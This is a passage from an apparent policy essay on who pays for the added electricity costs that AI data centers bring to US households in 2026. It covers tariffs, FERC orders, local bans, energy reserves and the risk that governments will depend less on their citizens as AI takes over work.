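| Who pays for the line | Existing customers' share of the line | Their added wholesale cost | Total |
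|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by use | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| The data center | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The tariff removes only a third of the increase. The split is similar in the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues. To protect existing customers fully, a regulator would have to charge the data center another $10 million, or 5 cents per kWh, and refund it to everyone else. The company would dispute the amount, since nobody can observe what the wholesale price would have been without the data center.

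Another option is to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, so that their demand doesn't raise the price for everyone else. The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, writes that plans from PJM's board and from the White House and governors left open whether and how to do this. Jacobs (2026), in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, calls the protections so far half-measures and worries most about the cost of power plants.

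### Bringing new power, or giving it up at peaks

A data center can avoid raising the wholesale price if its owner adds as much supply as the data center uses. In the hypothetical grid with 103,000 MW of plants, another 3,000 MW would lower the capacity price enough to save customers more than $8 billion a year. At recent costs for gas plants, the new capacity would cost about $0.9 billion a year. The saving is much larger than the cost because the lower price applies to every plant on the grid.

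A rule that makes AI companies secure their own power protects other users only if that power is new. A company that signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant leaves less power for everyone else, just as if it had bought the power on the market. But new plants take years to build, and gas plants pollute the air nearby.

Cutting power use at peaks takes less time to arrange. A 1,000 MW data center that shut down for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6 percent of its operating time. At the estimated revenue of $1.14 per kWh, the shutdowns would cost about $57 million a year if the company couldn't move the work to another hour or place. A new gas plant of the same size would cost roughly $300 million a year, though it would earn some of that back by selling power. Shutting down at peaks is therefore cheap as long as shortages are rare, but it helps little if the grid is short of power for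 much of the year.

PJM proposed a rule of this kind, which would have let new data centers connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, rejected most of the plan in October. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). For now, data centers in PJM have no general duty to lose power before homes do.

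A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their power use when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, offers large customers a connection for up to seven years if they let it interrupt their service. In Illinois, the proposed POWER Act would make data centers choose between bringing new clean power and accepting power cuts when demand is high, according to The Times Weekly's *Consumer watchdog calls on General Assembly to pass POWER Act* (2026). In July, Moskowitz was still urging legislators to pass it in *Will Illinois meet the moment to rein in data centers* (2026).

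### Promises and binding rules

Much of what American officials announced in 2026 does not yet require data centers to do anything.

| Measure | Whether it is binding | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State large-load tariffs | Yes, where regulators have approved them | More states are adopting them | Fewer requests in Ohio |
| White House pledge (March) | No | More than 300 signers | Much of the promised power is late |
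| FERC's orders on grid access (June) | Grid operators have to respond; data centers have no new duties yet | Grid operators have filed proposals | None yet |
| House ratepayer bill (September) | States would only have to consider a standard | Stalled in the Senate | None |
| Local moratoriums | Yes, within each community | Numerous cities and towns have enacted them | Some projects stopped or moved |

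According to congress.wiki, technology companies promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to accept separate rates and to pay for the power plants and wires built for them, whether or not they use the power. If companies kept this promise, they would pay for power plants as well, which a tariff for wires doesn't cover. But the pledge is voluntary, so a household whose bill rises can't use it to claim a refund.

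*The US Is Making Data Centers Pay For Grid Access* (Greenbaum, 2026) cites reports that more than 60 percent of the power supply companies had promised for 2027 was not yet under construction. The companies may have intended to keep their promises, since the scarcity of turbines and grid equipment could explain the delay. But a promise to pay for a power plant does not lower prices until the plant is running.

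On June 18, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. The orders cover matters such as faster studies, flexible service and keeping other customers from paying data centers' costs. The Energy Department had suggested making large customers pay for all the grid upgrades they need. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders instead let each region propose its own approach and don't themselves change any rates.

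*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM does not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network. In the grid operators' November replies, PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers in a single one-year review, while other grid operators proposed rules on flexible use, bringing new capacity and disclosing costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Faster connections may raise household prices if data centers come online sooner but power plants don't.

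The House passed its ratepayer bill by 417 votes to 3. Under the bill, states would have one year to start considering whether large computing facilities should pay for the grid upgrades they need, and two years to decide. States could still decide against it, because under current law Congress can't force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set rates (Gold, 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*).

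On September 30, the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Most Democrats opposed it as too weak, and their leader, Charles Schumer, called it "toothless", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start over.

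The division of authority between Washington and the states makes it difficult to protect households fully from rising electricity costs. States set household rates, while FERC oversees the wholesale markets where much of the increase begins. PJM ran into this problem when it planned a special purchase of additional power supplies. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM said the plan would work only if states protected their retail customers from the cost. FERC then approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase.

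### Refusing to let data centers build

Local governments can refuse to allow data centers. In early 2026, developers canceled 20 data center projects worth $41 billion after local campaigns against them. That is about a tenth of what the largest technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025, so the opposition was large enough to affect the industry's plans. Some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or money, and developers may build replacements elsewhere. The cancellations are good evidence that a community can keep out a particular data center, but weak evidence that such campaigns reduce the total amount of computing.

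Refusing a data center protects nearby land, water and air better than it protects electricity bills. Sherman (2026), of the Citizens Utility Board, points out that utilities spread delivery costs over their whole service area and that capacity auctions cover several states. If a town in Illinois turns away a data center and it opens in Ohio instead, the town may still pay a higher capacity price.

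Legislators in several states have introduced bills for statewide bans on data centers. These would cover a larger area than local bans, but a data center that moved across a state line could remain on the same grid. Some states are also trying to increase the supply of electricity. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025) lists laws in Indiana, Maryland and South Carolina that encourage new power plants or make them easier to build.

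### A reserve of energy for people

A reserve sets aside part of a resource everywhere, whereas a ban keeps machines out of one place. Noah Smith's proposed limits on data centers' use of energy and land would work as a reserve. They would also support his argument that comparative advantage can keep human pay high. If AI can use only a fixed amount of energy, its owners have to choose which work to give it and have more reason to leave other work to people.

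Suppose the town, which has 100 units of power and cannot add more, reserves 80 units for households and lets them buy that power at whatever price clears their part of the market.

| Data center's demand | Households without a reserve | Households with 80 units reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units, at up to 50 each | 60 units at a price of 30 | 80 units at a price of 20 |
| Any amount, at 50 each | 20 units at a price of 50 | 80 units at a price of 20 |

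With a reserve, the company's wealth no longer affects how much power households get, so a reserve is most useful against the unlimited buyer in the long-run scenarios. But when the company wants 40 units, the reserve keeps 20 of them in homes, where they are worth about 500 in total, even though the company would have paid up to 1,000 for them. A reserve also doesn't ensure that poor households get their share, since richer ones can outbid them for the 80 reserved units.

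In a much larger economy, the resources reserved for people would be a small part of supply. Today's total electricity use, for example, is 2.4 percent of what solar farms covering an area the size of the world's arable land could supply, so expense would hardly be a reason to refuse people that amount. Reserving land is harder, because people would need to keep much of the best farmland even if the economy grew 1,000-fold.

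### Cash or direct provision

Song also compares giving people money to buy what they need with supplying the goods directly, when both policies cost the government the same amount. People who receive cash can buy the same goods or something they prefer, so cash is at least as good for them by their own judgment. But some will choose to buy less of the good than the government wants everyone to have. If the aim is to secure a minimum, supplying exactly that amount does so at the lowest possible cost.

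Suppose a household needs 10 kWh of electricity a day to stay safely warm but buys only 6, at 20 cents per kWh. It spends a quarter of any extra money on electricity.

| Daily support | Cost | Electricity used | Extra money for other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2.00 | 8.5 kWh | $1.50 |
| 10 kWh that the household can't resell | $2.00 | 10 kWh | $1.20 |
| Enough cash to reach 10 kWh | $3.20 | 10 kWh | $2.40 |

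The household would rather have $2 in cash than 10 kWh of electricity, perhaps because it needs medicine more than heat. A government that wants to make people better off by their own judgment should usually give cash. Providing electricity is a cheaper way to prevent deaths from cold, but only if the government knows how much people need. Song notes that the comparison can change if one person's consumption affects others or if people have trouble sticking to their plans.

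Song's result applies to goods that industry can keep producing at the same cost. When supply is fixed, giving households cash can leave them with no more of the good than before. Suppose the government gives households in the town without a reserve enough money to buy 20 more units at any given price. The data center still buys its 40 units, so the price rises from 30 to 40 and households still get 60. They spend 2,400 instead of 1,800, and the plant owners receive the difference. Giving cash only to poor households would help them, but at the expense of other households rather than the data center.

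For a fixed, publicly owned resource, Song also considers giving people points that they can't sell. If everyone receives the same number, everyone gets the same amount of the resource, however rich they are. This ignores differences in need. A person who depends on an electric medical device would get no more power than a neighbor who doesn't, and couldn't buy the neighbor's share. Giving more points to people with greater needs would solve this problem but give everyone a reason to exaggerate their needs.

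### When governments no longer depend on people

All of these tools require a government that wants to use them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. A government that wanted a productive workforce and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They write that such investments helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

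AI could make governments less dependent on taxes from their residents. Suppose a city must decide whether to reserve its water for residents or give it to an automated factory. Today the residents pay $500 million a year in taxes, and the factory would pay $100 million. If machines later take over most work, the residents might pay $20 million and the factory $1 billion. Reserving the water for residents, which brings the city an extra $400 million a year today, would then cost it $980 million a year. Voters could still insist on it, but officials would no longer have a financial reason to agree.

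People might also find it harder to force a government to listen. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police who could refuse an order, but automated weapons and surveillance would remove that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue even as officials relied on AI systems to write and interpret laws that few people understood. Replacing lost wages with public support could make matters worse, because the state would gain economic power over its citizens and could threaten to cut off the electricity and food it supplies.

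The closest real examples of governments that don't depend economically on their people are rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. These governments can often ignore public opinion more easily. This suggests that people could lose political power as AI takes over production, but it is weaker evidence that they would lose necessities. Several Gulf monarchies have long sold their citizens electricity and water far below cost, which may be partly to keep the loyalty of people whose support they still need. That reason would weaken if machines also replaced the army and the civil service.

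Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Its history suggests that institutions can survive a new source of income if they are already strong. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so no country has yet tested what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work or taxes.

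### Public opposition in 2026

The public had considerable political influence in 2026. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill aimed at voter anger over data centers, and few issues in Congress unite the parties that much. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in late August, 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Gold reports that 61 percent of voters in a September poll by The New York Times and Siena University opposed building data centers at all.

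The vote was nearly unanimous partly because the bill required so little. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill's direct effect would be limited. So far, the firmest protections have come from state regulators and local governments, which can attach conditions to a connection or refuse a permit. These protections still leave many households exposed to higher wholesale prices.

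The opposition also relied on the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Legislators in close races wanted votes, and companies needed local permits and customers. Towns could turn down a data center because they had other sources of income. If machines did nearly all the work, a town that refused them might have almost no tax base, while a neighboring town that accepted them became rich. Voters could still win under those conditions, but the campaigns of 2026 don't show that they would.

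If Norway's experience is a guide, people have the best chance of securing a lasting share before governments start to depend on income from machines. An ordinary law reserving energy or farmland might not be enough, because a later legislature could repeal it. Putting the reserve in a constitution or giving people property rights in it would make it harder to take away, as long as courts and officials still enforced those rights.
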